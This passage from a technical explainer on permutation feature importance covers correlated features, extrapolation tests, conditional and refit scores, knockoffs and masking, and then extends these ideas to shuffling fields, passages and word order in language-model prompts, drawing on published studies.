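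Whether these scores are wrong depends on what they are meant to measure. Hooker and colleagues treat them as estimates of the scores that the same calculation would give for the true relationship, and by that standard x₂ should score zero. Someone auditing a particular forest has less reason to object, because that forest's output does change when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed. But the auditor still has a problem, because much of this dependence shows up only on rows that will never occur.

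The size of the effect varies between models and datasets. In one analysis in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), plain shuffling inflated the scores of two correlated columns, TAX and RAD. One of the two scores was about 300% higher than under one method that restricts shuffling to plausible values, and about 200% higher than under another. The random forest's scores were affected much less than those of the other models, so forests are not always the worst case.

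### Why earlier simulations disagreed about the direction

The features in the 2007 simulations by Strobl and colleagues were all independent, although the simulations are sometimes cited as evidence on correlation, including by Hooker and colleagues. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) did test correlated features in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. They simulated an outcome from twelve features, of which the first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and the rest were independent. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) reused the design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* and calculated how strongly each feature alone correlates with the outcome. The last column below shows the permutation importance each feature would have in a perfect model, calculated as 2β², where β is the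 feature's coefficient.

| Features | Correlated group | Coefficient | Correlation with outcome | Score for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | yes | 5 | 0.82 | 50 |
| X₃ | yes | 2 | 0.80 | 8 |
| X₄ | yes | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| X₅, X₆ | no | −5 | −0.36 | 50 |
| X₇ | no | −2 | −0.15 | 8 |
| X₈ to X₁₂ | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 500 runs, Strobl and colleagues found that forests greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated features. The first of two causes they identified is that a tree's first split considers each feature alone, which makes X₄ look like a strong predictor. X₄ has no effect of its own, but it is correlated with X₁, X₂ and X₃, so a regression on X₄ alone would give it a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. Forests that chose among several candidate features at each split picked X₃ and X₄ for the first split more often than X₅ and X₆, whose true effects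 are much larger. The overestimation was greatest when each split had few candidates, because X₄ then had less competition from the features it is correlated with.

The other cause is the shuffle itself, which breaks a feature's links with both the outcome and the other features. Strobl and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. The expected score is zero if the feature is jointly independent of the outcome and all other features. A positive score can therefore arise because the feature depends on the outcome or because it depends on other features, although an analyst usually cares only about the first.

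In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. Once severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of deaths.

Nicodemus and colleagues ran the same design with 2,000 observations, 500 repetitions and 5,000 trees per forest, and also found higher scores for the correlated features. When they set all coefficients to zero, so that no feature affected the outcome, this inflation almost vanished, and the typical scores of correlated and uncorrelated features differed by about 0.014. The exception was the scaled score, which was still higher for correlated features.

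Strobl and colleagues had reported that forests select correlated features more often, while an earlier paper by Nicodemus and Malley had reported that they select uncorrelated ones more often. Nicodemus and colleagues found both patterns in the same forests. Correlated features were chosen more often for the first split in a tree if they were associated with the outcome. Across all splits, strong uncorrelated features were chosen slightly more often, because near-copies can replace each other in a tree and so each is used less. Differences in the permitted depth of the trees explained the rest of the disagreement between the earlier papers.

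The disagreement with Gregorutti and colleagues has another cause. Strobl, Nicodemus and Hooker all keep the coefficients fixed when they compare correlated with uncorrelated features. A perfect model's scores then don't depend on correlation, so any rise in the scores comes from error in the fitted model. Gregorutti and colleagues instead fix each feature's association with the outcome. The coefficients then have to shrink as the correlation grows, which lowers the correct scores too.

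In the table's design, X₁ would have a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome if the first four features were independent. Raising their mutual correlation to 0.9 while keeping the coefficients fixed increases this to 0.82. Whether correlation raises or lowers importance therefore depends on which quantity is held fixed. In practice, an analyst has one dataset and knows neither the true coefficients nor whether a given score is too high or too low.

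Some researchers also dispute that a high score for a feature like X₄ is a bias. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter on random forests, describes such a score as "not outright wrong", because there are several legitimate concepts of importance. Nicodemus and colleagues give genetics as an example of where these scores can help. Markers close together on a chromosome tend to be correlated, so a cluster of high scores can point to the region that contains the causal variant. The scores would still mislead a researcher who wants to know which marker is responsible.

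### Testing for extrapolation

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test for whether shuffling has pushed a random forest too far from its training data. For each row, the test finds the training points that share a leaf with that row in each tree, and averages their distance from it. The average will be small for a row in a well-populated region and large for an implausible row, such as one describing a retired schoolgirl.

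Even shuffling an independent feature produces some distance, so the test needs a standard of comparison. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers between 0 and 1, which is certain to be independent of everything else. After training, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Shuffle the feature of interest and record each row's average distance to its leaf neighbours.
2. Do the same for the random column.
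3. Take the difference between the two distances for each row, and average these differences.
4. Swap the two labels at random within each row, recompute the average, and repeat many times.

The p-value is the share of random relabellings that give a more extreme average than the real labelling does. A low p-value means that shuffling the feature moves rows away from the training data in a way that shuffling an independent column does not.

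In a simulation with 500 observations and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the medians for the other features were well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair made from the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but each nearly determines the other, so an analyst who checked only correlations would have missed the problem. With a correlation of 0.25, the results were less clear. The middle half of the p-values ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and the scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc advise against treating 0.05 as a strict cutoff because mild extrapolation can still reorder features with similar scores.

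They judge the test by whether low p-values coincide with a large gap between plain and conditional permutation importance. The two coincided in data on 178 Italian wines, for instance for alcohol content and colour intensity. But the conditional score is a questionable standard. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns, using a simulated pair of features as an example, that it can substantially underestimate importance when features are highly correlated. In the linear example at the start of this section, the plain score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.38, even though the model makes no extrapolation error. A low p-value therefore shows that the shuffled rows are unusual, but not that the model's predictions for them are wrong.

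The test also fails with many features, because distances between points become nearly equal whether or not a row is realistic. In simulations with 50 to 150 observations, the p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few summary components. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between plain and conditional scores, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test patients.

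TRIP works only for trees and forests, since other models have no leaves. It also can't detect masking. Ten identical copies of a feature would trigger the warning, but the result wouldn't show that their joint importance is 100 times each copy's score.

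## Corrections for correlation and what each one measures

Plain shuffling gives each feature in the two-feature example (f = x₁ + x₂, correlation 0.9) a score of 2, even though many of the shuffled rows are unlike any real row. The usual corrections either choose more plausible replacement values or train a new model without the feature. Both also change what the score measures, so the same feature in the same data can correctly score 2, 0.38 or 0.19, depending on the method.

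### Deriving 0.38 and 0.19

If both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, x₂ predicts x₁ up to a remainder r:

x₁ = 0.9x₂ + r

The remainder is independent of x₂ and has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Conditional replacement keeps x₂ and draws a new remainder r′, so the new value is x₁′ = 0.9x₂ + r′. The model's error becomes:

y − (x₁′ + x₂) = r − r′ + ε

Since r and r′ are independent and each has variance 0.19, the expected squared error is 0.38 + σ². Subtracting the original loss of σ² leaves 0.38.

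Refit importance instead drops x₁ and trains a new model on x₂ alone. The best such model predicts 1.9x₂, because it also uses x₂ to estimate x₁. Its error is r + ε, so the loss rises by 0.19.

The conditional score is twice the refit score because the new model in effect replaces r with its average, zero, while conditional replacement swaps r for another random value, which adds the same amount of noise again. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that this relationship holds generally for squared error and the best possible model. Half the conditional score and the refit score then both equal the variance in the prediction that remains once all other features are known. With other loss functions, these two quantities can differ.

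For linear models, Hooker and Mentch extend their formula for plain shuffling to the other two scores. Averaged over examples, the three are:

- plain shuffling: 2β² Var(xⱼ)
- conditional replacement: 2β² Var(xⱼ | other features)
- refitting without the feature: β² Var(xⱼ | other features)

### Shuffling among similar examples

The simplest form of conditional replacement is to shuffle a feature only among examples that resemble each other. A bank could shuffle jobs among applicants of similar age, so that a schoolgirl might receive another teenager's job but not a pensioner's. Strobl and colleagues (2008) built a version for random forests that takes the groups from the trees themselves:

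1. Choose the features to condition on. In their simulations, these were all features whose correlation with the feature of interest was at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect every value at which the tree splits one of those features. Extend each split across the whole dataset to form a grid.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest among out-of-bag examples in the same cell of the grid.
4. Measure the fall in accuracy and average it over all trees.

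This needs no additional model but works only for trees. The expected score is zero if the feature is independent of the outcome given the conditioning features.

In the twelve-feature simulation from the previous section, the correlated features X₁ and X₂ now scored almost the same as the uncorrelated X₅ and X₆, whose coefficients are equally large. The scores of X₃ and X₄ fell but were still too high. Strobl and colleagues regard the closer match with the coefficients as an improvement, but full conditional replacement would not produce it. The other three correlated features leave only 13% of X₁'s variance unexplained, so in a perfect model X₁ would score 6.6 and X₅ would score 50. The grid was probably too coarse to preserve all of the correlation, and the forest's bias toward correlated features may have raised the scores further.

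The method also changed the ranking of properties in real data on 310 amino acid sequences, where a forest used 104 chemical properties to predict whether a sequence binds. The property pol3, which is correlated only with properties that have little influence, rose from 11th to 7th place. The property h2y8, which is correlated with other influential properties, fell from 8th to 9th.

### Drawing values from a fitted model

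Another option is to model the feature. In Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's version, called conditional model reliance, the analyst predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors across examples, and adds them back to the predictions. In the two-feature example this means shuffling r, so it gives 0.38.

Shuffling the errors assumes that their spread is the same for every example. *LUCID* (2026) gives a counterexample in which x₁ always has mean zero but its standard deviation equals the absolute value of x₂. When x₂ = 0.1, plausible values of x₁ lie within a few tenths of zero, but the shuffled errors have a standard deviation of 1. This makes the scores for individual examples wrong, but the mistakes cancel out over the whole dataset, so the global score is exactly right.

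Shuffled errors can also push a value outside its possible range. Borgonovo, Cappelli, Lu, Plischke and Rudin address this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* by converting each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that a value at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. They shuffle the prediction errors on this scale and then convert the results back, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features are jointly normal after the conversion.

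They also propose drawing knockoffs (explained below) on the same scale and computing importance from accumulated local effects plots. These plots divide a feature's range into short intervals. For each example, the software moves the feature only to the two ends of its current interval and records how much the prediction changes. One of their indices averages the squares of these changes, and another averages the squared slopes.

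Borgonovo and colleagues tested the methods on the ten-feature formula from the previous section, with 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional score is 0.033 for x₁ and x₂, which have a coefficient of 1, and 0.044 for x₇, which has a coefficient of 0.5, so the correct ranking by this score puts x₁ below x₇. Error shuffling and knockoffs on the normal scale came close to the true scores for linear models and neural networks, but their results varied more for random forests. The index based on squared changes was far off. The index based on slopes gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, so it reflected the coefficients but not the correlation.

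Their most striking result comes from a linear regression with pairwise interactions that predicts Boston house prices. They trained it on 80% of the 506 records, and it explained 92% of the variance in the rest. Plain shuffling of a column called ZN gave a score of about 220, although the prices have a variance of only 84. The model therefore did far worse on shuffled rows than it would have by predicting the average price for every house. Error shuffling on the normal scale reduced the score to 0.72, but knockoffs reduced it only to 54. In theory the two should agree if the features follow a Gaussian copula and the model predicts perfectly, so the 75-fold difference suggests these conditions are far from met.

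### Conditional draws from adversarial random forests

Methods that assume normality are poorly suited to categorical columns such as job or region. The R package from Burk and colleagues offers a fast Gaussian sampler for numerical features and a slower sampler, based on adversarial random forests, for data that mix numbers and categories. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) develops the forest-based approach into an importance measure.

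The algorithm makes fake rows by shuffling every column separately, and trains a forest to tell them from real ones. As long as the forest is right more than half the time, the algorithm draws more realistic fakes from the forest's leaves and trains a new forest. Once the forest does no better than guessing, the features are approximately independent within each leaf. To draw a new job for the sixteen-year-old applicant, the algorithm picks a leaf, favoring those that fit the rest of her application, and samples a job from it.

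Leaf size determines how strict the conditioning is. Very small leaves contain so little variation that the replacement hardly differs from the original, and a test can miss features that matter. This risk qualifies the view of Strobl and colleagues that, in theory, conditioning too strictly does no harm. Very large leaves make the method resemble plain shuffling. With at least 20 examples per leaf, a test at the 5% level flagged an irrelevant feature in about 5% of 10,000 simulated datasets.

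A trained adversarial forest can condition on any subset of features without retraining. Blesch and colleagues applied one to 8,645 hourly records of bicycle rentals. Conditioning on all other features greatly reduced the scores of hour, temperature and humidity, but barely changed the score of workday, which the weather doesn't predict. Conditioning on season alone removed most of temperature's score. An analyst can therefore find which features make another redundant.

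Errors in the conditional model do not always matter. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) cites a result that either a good sampler or a good predictive model is enough to identify features that add nothing. A good model ignores such a feature, so a badly chosen replacement has no effect. If the replacements are realistic, even a poor model predicts the altered rows as well as the real ones. *Semi-knockoffs* also warns that ordinary t-tests are invalid for conditional scores, because the variance of the score vanishes when the feature adds nothing. Blesch and colleagues used t-tests and found false-positive rates close to 5%, but only in the settings they simulated.

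### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that serve as controls. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) constructs them without using the outcome. The copies are correlated with each other and with the other features in the same way as the originals. More precisely, swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The analyst then measures how strongly each original and each copy is associated with the outcome, and selects only the originals with a clearly stronger association than their copies.

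The result is a list of features, chosen so that the false discovery rate stays below a set limit:

FDR = E[ number of irrelevant features selected / number of features selected ]

A feature counts as irrelevant if it gives no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. With a limit of 10%, at most a tenth of the selected features are irrelevant on average. The guarantee holds for any number of features and any relationship between them and the outcome, but researchers must know the distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues consider this reasonable in genetics, where researchers often know far more about how genetic markers vary together than about how they cause disease. In data on Crohn's disease, their method yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

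Knockoffs were designed to identify which features are informative about the outcome, while limiting false discoveries. They don't measure how much a particular trained model relies on each feature.

### Training a new model

Leaving a feature out and refitting requires no model of the features. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) calls this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The analyst trains one model on all the features and another without feature j, then compares their prediction errors on new examples. Each feature requires an additional training run, which takes little compute for a small regression but an enormous amount for a language model.

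Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, describe plain shuffling as a measure of predictive sensitivity and refitting as a measure of model necessity. In linear regression, they relate the square root of the refit score to the t-statistic, the usual measure of whether a coefficient differs detectably from zero:

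t = √(refit score) × √((n − 1) / σ²)

A high refit score therefore indicates that the data contain strong evidence for the feature's own contribution. The score is useful for deciding which columns to collect, but it can describe an existing model badly. Suppose a model ignores x₁ and predicts 1.9x₂. Plain shuffling of x₂ gives a score of 7.2, and conditional replacement gives 0.72. The refit score is zero, because a new model trained without x₂ can predict 1.9x₁ and do just as well. Using the refit score to audit the original model would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that x₂, the only feature it uses, is unimportant.

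Permute-and-relearn is a variant that shuffles the column in the training data and trains a new model on the result. The column becomes useless, but the number of features stays the same, which makes the comparison between the two models fairer. In the two-feature example, the new model learns to ignore the shuffled column, so the score is again 0.19. (One theorem in Hooker and colleagues gives twice this value, but another in the same paper implies 0.19.)

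When Hooker and colleagues applied permute-and-relearn to hourly bicycle data, temperature ranked as quite unimportant, although the standard out-of-bag score ranked it high. But they found that the method can produce false positives. They added noise features to ten real ones, gave each a correlation of 0.7 with one of the ten, and tested whether the noise features as a group improved prediction. The noise features did not, so a test at the 5% level should have detected an improvement in about 5% of trials. With shuffled replacements the rate was often much higher, especially when there were many noise features. Shuffling had removed their correlation with the real features as well as any link to the outcome, so the models trained with the original and shuffled features differed in more than the information they had. Replacements drawn from the true conditional distribution, or from knockoffs,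 kept the rate near 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend conditional replacement followed by retraining as the best available standard. It also requires the most computation, because it needs both a model of the features and new training runs.

### Near-copies score zero

Conditional and refit scores avoid extrapolation, but they make masking worse. The table extends the two-feature example to other correlations, with the model fixed at x₁ + x₂.

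| Score | Correlation 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, plain shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁, conditional replacement | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0 |
| x₁, refitting without it | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both, shuffled together | 4 | 7.6 | 7.96 | 8 |
| Both, refitting without them | 2 | 3.8 | 3.98 | 4 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the individual scores fall to zero while the pair becomes more important. A score of zero is useful to someone choosing which columns to keep, because it means that either feature can be dropped, though not necessarily both.

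A feature can score zero even when it is the only one the model uses. In an example from Du and colleagues, x₁ is the square of x₂ and the model uses only x₁. Both features score zero, x₁ because x₂ determines it completely and x₂ because the model doesn't use it.

Shuffling or removing correlated features together solves this problem. Hooker and colleagues say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. Group shuffling without retraining takes no more computation than plain shuffling and applies to the model under study. It preserves the relationships within the group but not those between the group and other features, so the model may still have to extrapolate.

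The analyst also has to choose the groups. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes grouping features by their correlation among examples with the same outcome, either around one feature of interest or by clustering all the features. This can group features that are uncorrelated in the full data. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and y is close to their sum, then among examples with the same y, a high x₁ goes with a low x₂, so the two appear strongly correlated.

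Some researchers want individual scores that correlation doesn't reduce. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, estimate what the refit score would have been if the feature had been independent of the others. In the two-feature example, this score is 1 at every correlation, half the plain shuffling score. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that plain shuffling gives twice the decorrelated score if the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly. In that case, the correction doesn't change how the features rank.

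When the model is imperfect, the data may not be enough to determine a feature's importance. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that when a feature is perfectly correlated with the others, its decorrelated importance cannot be estimated, and its confidence interval should be infinitely long. Such an interval is more informative than a score of zero, which could be mistaken for evidence that the feature is unimportant. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) disputes that importance scores should always exclude the effects of correlation, because the right choice depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

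Du and colleagues instead give every feature credit for information it shares. Their method converts the features into independent components, measures each component's importance, and assigns that importance back to the original features according to how strongly each varies with the component. For linear models with normally distributed features, it reproduces a classical decomposition that gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.9 each, which add up to 3.8, the variance of the model's predictions. Du and colleagues describe their method as a family of measures because the scores depend on how the analyst constructs the components. With identical features, for example, the classical decomposition gives each one 2, while a worked example in their paper uses other components and gives each one 4.

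### When plain shuffling is the right measure

An auditor may want to know what a trained model does when one input changes and the rest stay the same. Plain shuffling measures this directly. If a software error attached the wrong incomes to loan applications, the plain score for income would be the resulting rise in the lender's loss. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) agrees with Chen and colleagues that the choice depends on the purpose. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) recommends marginal methods for auditing and debugging.

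Critics reply that the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be unrelated to what it learned. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two, so nothing in training determined how the model should respond when only one of the three changes.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested how much attributions that use marginal replacement depend on a model's behaviour in regions with almost no data. The experiment altered a model's behaviour only in those regions. All the resulting classifiers had a test accuracy of at least 99.5%, so they were hard to tell apart on real examples, yet their attributions differed significantly. Permutation importance has the same problem because it also evaluates the model in those regions.

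An auditor can answer that these classifiers are different functions and that a faithful measure should detect the difference. This is a good answer if the unusual inputs could occur. For example, an applicant can misstate her job and leave everything else unchanged, so the model's response to that combination matters to the bank. But a feature that is the product of two others can't change while both stay the same, unless the data are corrupted. A plain score for such a feature mostly describes behaviour that will never affect anyone.

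In the Boston regression, the score of 220 for ZN correctly predicts the effect of scrambling that column, and a company worried about faulty data should take it seriously. But the score is almost no help in understanding how the model values houses when the column is correct.

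## Shuffling the inputs of a language model

Plain shuffling works on a table because every row has a value in every column. Prompts have no such columns. The fifth word of the loan prompt in the first section is "Job", but if another applicant's prompt began "Income: about 3,600 a year", its fifth word would be "year". Swapping the two words would garble both prompts without testing anything a bank might want to know. To apply permutation importance to a language model, an analyst must first choose a unit of text that has a counterpart in other prompts.

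### Fields, passages and word order

A named field in prompts built from a template is the closest match to a column. Every loan prompt has a job field, so the analyst can replace the job in each prompt with the job from another, randomly chosen prompt. This is ordinary permutation importance with marginal replacement, and correlation distorts it in the same ways.

An analyst can also swap whole passages, such as the note in a loan prompt or a document that a search tool added to a question. The note about the sixteen-year-old contains her age, her schooling, her Saturday job and her mother's offer to co-sign, so swapping it measures their joint importance.

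The new passage should go in the same place as the old one, because position alone can matter. *Order Matters* (2025) found that rearranging the same worked examples in a prompt changed the results about as much as choosing different examples. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested prompts that contain many items to process and found accuracy gaps of 42.6 to 74.1 percentage points between orderings, which remained under every prompt tried. *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (2025), however, found no significant difference between two random orderings of the lists in a prompt on 22 datasets, although a test this small could miss a moderate difference.

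Shuffling the words within a single prompt, by contrast, changes only their order, so the rise in loss measures what order contributes. If scrambling the words of the note doesn't change the decision, the model may still rely heavily on "16" and "school".

### Swapping a field, step by step

Suppose a bank has 500 loan prompts with eight fields each, and knows the correct decision for every one. It can measure the importance of each field as follows:

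1. Run every original prompt once and record the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse" as the next token. Divide the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the two, and take the negative logarithm. The average over all prompts is the original loss.
2. Choose a field, such as job. Deal the 500 job values back to the 500 prompts at random and leave all other text unchanged.
3. Run the altered prompts and compute the average loss against the original correct answers.
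4. Subtract the original loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with nine more shuffles and average the ten results. Then do the same for the other fields.

This takes 8 × 500 × 10 = 40,000 model calls, plus 500 for the original prompts. Each call takes little compute because it returns the probabilities of both answers without generating any text.

The division in step 1 matters when the model gives some probability to other tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "refuse", and the model originally gives it 0.72, "approve" 0.08, and all other tokens 0.20. After a swap, the figures are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40. Without the division, the loss rises by 0.69. With it, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and the loss rises by 0.41. The difference comes from tokens that are not decisions, such as the start of a request for more information. A bank that cares about such replies should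 use the loss without the division.

Having too few examples usually adds more noise than having too few shuffles, so a bank with 5,000 labelled prompts would do better to use them all and shuffle each field once. This takes 45,000 calls, only slightly more than before. A bank that doesn't know the correct decisions can instead measure how much each swap changes the log-probability of "approve".

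Extrapolation is harder to judge for a language model than for a random forest. The forest learned from the bank's own records, so the analyst can check which combinations were rare in them. The language model learned from general text that may contain no loan prompts in this format, so the bank's records are a poor guide to what is unfamiliar to it. A language model can also respond to a contradiction between fields. When "retired" appears above a note about a schoolgirl, it may answer "refuse" because the application looks fraudulent, and the job field then gets a score that has little to do with jobs. The bank can check for this by comparing the rise in loss on prompts where the new job contradicts the note with the rise on prompts where it doesn't.

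Redundancy causes the opposite error, as it does with tabular data. If the model can read the income from the note, its performance may drop little when only the income field changes. To measure their joint importance, the bank can replace both the field and the note with those of a single other applicant.

In a related experiment, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) writes loan records with 21 features as prompts and scores the features with PermutationExplainer. This tool estimates Shapley values, not permutation importance, and "permutation" in its name refers to the order in which it masks the features. It needs about 440 model calls per applicant, or 110,000 for the 250 applicants. Shuffling every feature ten times would take 52,750 calls for the same applicants, but would produce only one global score per feature. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses the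 same tool to compare a language model with a conventional model based on decision trees.

### What word-order experiments found

A made-up example in *Learning from Context* (2026) shows how shuffling can separate the effect of word order from that of content. The context is "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the". The next word has a probability of 20% after the full context, 10% when the words before the last four tokens are shuffled, and 5% when those words are removed. The earlier words therefore raise the log-probability by log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. Their order accounts for log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 of this, and their content for the other 0.69.

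In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues applied this kind of test to LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers. They trained the models on ordinary text and altered the context only at evaluation. Shuffling the 20 tokens just before the predicted word raised the loss considerably, but shuffling a 20-token window further back raised it far less. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect.

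To test whether the models used distant text at all, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the distant words with a random passage of the same length from the training data. The loss rose more than it did after shuffling, so the models did use the distant words, though not their order. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When they shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token sequence, the effect was minimal for words more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part.

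Shuffling may raise the loss in such a test because the shuffled text contains less information, or because the model never saw shuffled text in training and handles it badly. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore describe their measured losses as upper bounds. The losses would probably be lower for a model trained on altered text.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained such models. They used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and about 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model received no extra context, another received 512 extra tokens of ordinary text, and others received the same 512 tokens after a particular alteration. The alteration never touched the text that followed these tokens. O'Connor and Andreas then calculated the share of the usable information that each alteration removed:

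share removed = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss without extra context − loss with full context)

A share of 0 means the altered context is as useful as the original, and 1 means it is useless. The method applies the permute-and-relearn idea to text. The table gives the results for the first 256 tokens after the altered context (mid range) and the next 256 (long range).

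| Alteration of the extra context | Mid range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle all three-word groups, keeping each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the preceding 512 tokens of the same document | 55% | 69% |

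Changing the order of sentences did little damage, while separating neighbouring words did much more. Earlier text from the same document was a poor substitute for the original context (last row), which shows that the context supplied more than a general topic. The paper's abstract gives the loss from shuffling words within sentences as under 15% in both ranges, but this understates the long-range losses. In the long-range results, the two gentler forms of within-sentence shuffling removed 35% and 41%, and a completely random order within each sentence removed 55%.

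The 84% is consistent with the finding that order hardly matters beyond 50 tokens, because it is a share of a small benefit. In these experiments, extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by only about 4%. Shuffling can therefore remove most of what distant text contributes and still barely change the total loss.

O'Connor and Andreas also repeated their tests, altering the input only at evaluation. The two approaches agreed fairly well on shuffles that kept nearby words together, but not on deletions. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed just 13% of the usable information at mid range when the model had trained on such text. When it hadn't, this kind of deletion raised the loss substantially. From the second result alone, an analyst might have concluded that the model needs the information in the deleted words, but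 most of the increase in loss came from unfamiliar input.

The evaluation-only result is still the relevant one for an audit of an existing model, just as plain shuffling suits an audit better than refitting. The retrained result shows how much useful information a model of this type can get from the shuffled text.

Later work showed that shuffling may leave some order information behind. Earlier researchers had trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on sentences with shuffled words. Its average score on most of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell by only 3.3 points, which suggested that word order was unimportant. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to predict which of two words came first in the original sentence. The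 classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with 80% when it used a normally trained model and 50% when it used a model with no information about position.

One reason is that the earlier researchers had shuffled words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in order. This taught the model that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. On harder tests, training on shuffled text lowered scores more, by an average of 8.1 points over a group that included sentences where the meaning of "he" depends on who did what to whom.

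*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) separates the information lost by shuffling letters from the unfamiliarity it causes. Models trained on words with scrambled inner letters came close to models trained on clean text, and longer training could narrow the gap further, so this scrambling preserved most of the information. Scrambling all the letters of each word did lose information. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) scrambled whole sentences at evaluation, which cut two multilingual models' accuracy at predicting missing words by 91% to 98%. This drop could come from lost information, unfamiliar input, or both.

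*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) shuffles the inputs of larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only at evaluation. It uses the models only to measure the benefit of order in human language, by comparing intact and shuffled versions of the same context, up to 1,024 tokens long. But the models were trained on ordinary text, so the measured benefit also includes any harm from the unfamiliar shuffled input.

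### Writing prompts instead of shuffling them

A researcher studying a language model can write new prompts instead of accepting the correlations in a fixed table of loan records. In a factorial design, the prompts cover every combination of the chosen values, so each income appears equally often with each job and each note. The fields are then uncorrelated in the test set, like income and co-signer in the six-row loan table.

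A factorial design, which tests every combination of including and removing the inputs, can reveal redundancy that single shuffles miss. Suppose a researcher writes four versions of a prompt, with and without the income field and with and without "300 a month" in the note. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the two is present and 0.5 if neither is. Removing just one from the full prompt leaves the probability at 0.9. Adding the income field raises the probability by 0 when the note has the figure and by 0.4 when it doesn't, an average of 0.2. The difference between 0 and 0.4 is an interaction, and it shows that either statement can replace the other.

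Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a much larger experiment on the question "3+2=". Each prompt could include one of seven instructions or none before the question, along with any combination of ten solved examples, five with correct answers and five with wrong ones. This gives 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They ran every prompt through two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and divided the probability of "5" by its probability after the question alone. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each component raised or lowered this ratio.

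The wrong examples lowered the ratio in both models. For instance, "2+2=3" lowered it by 0.59 on average in Mistral and by 0.14 in GPT-OSS. The instructions had less predictable effects. Telling the model to pretend to be a math expert raised the ratio by 0.05 in Mistral but lowered it by 3.06 in GPT-OSS. When Lauziere and colleagues added interactions between examples, most of the selected pairs of wrong examples had positive interactions (11 of 14 in Mistral and 7 of 9 in GPT-OSS). A second wrong example therefore tended to lower the ratio less than the first.

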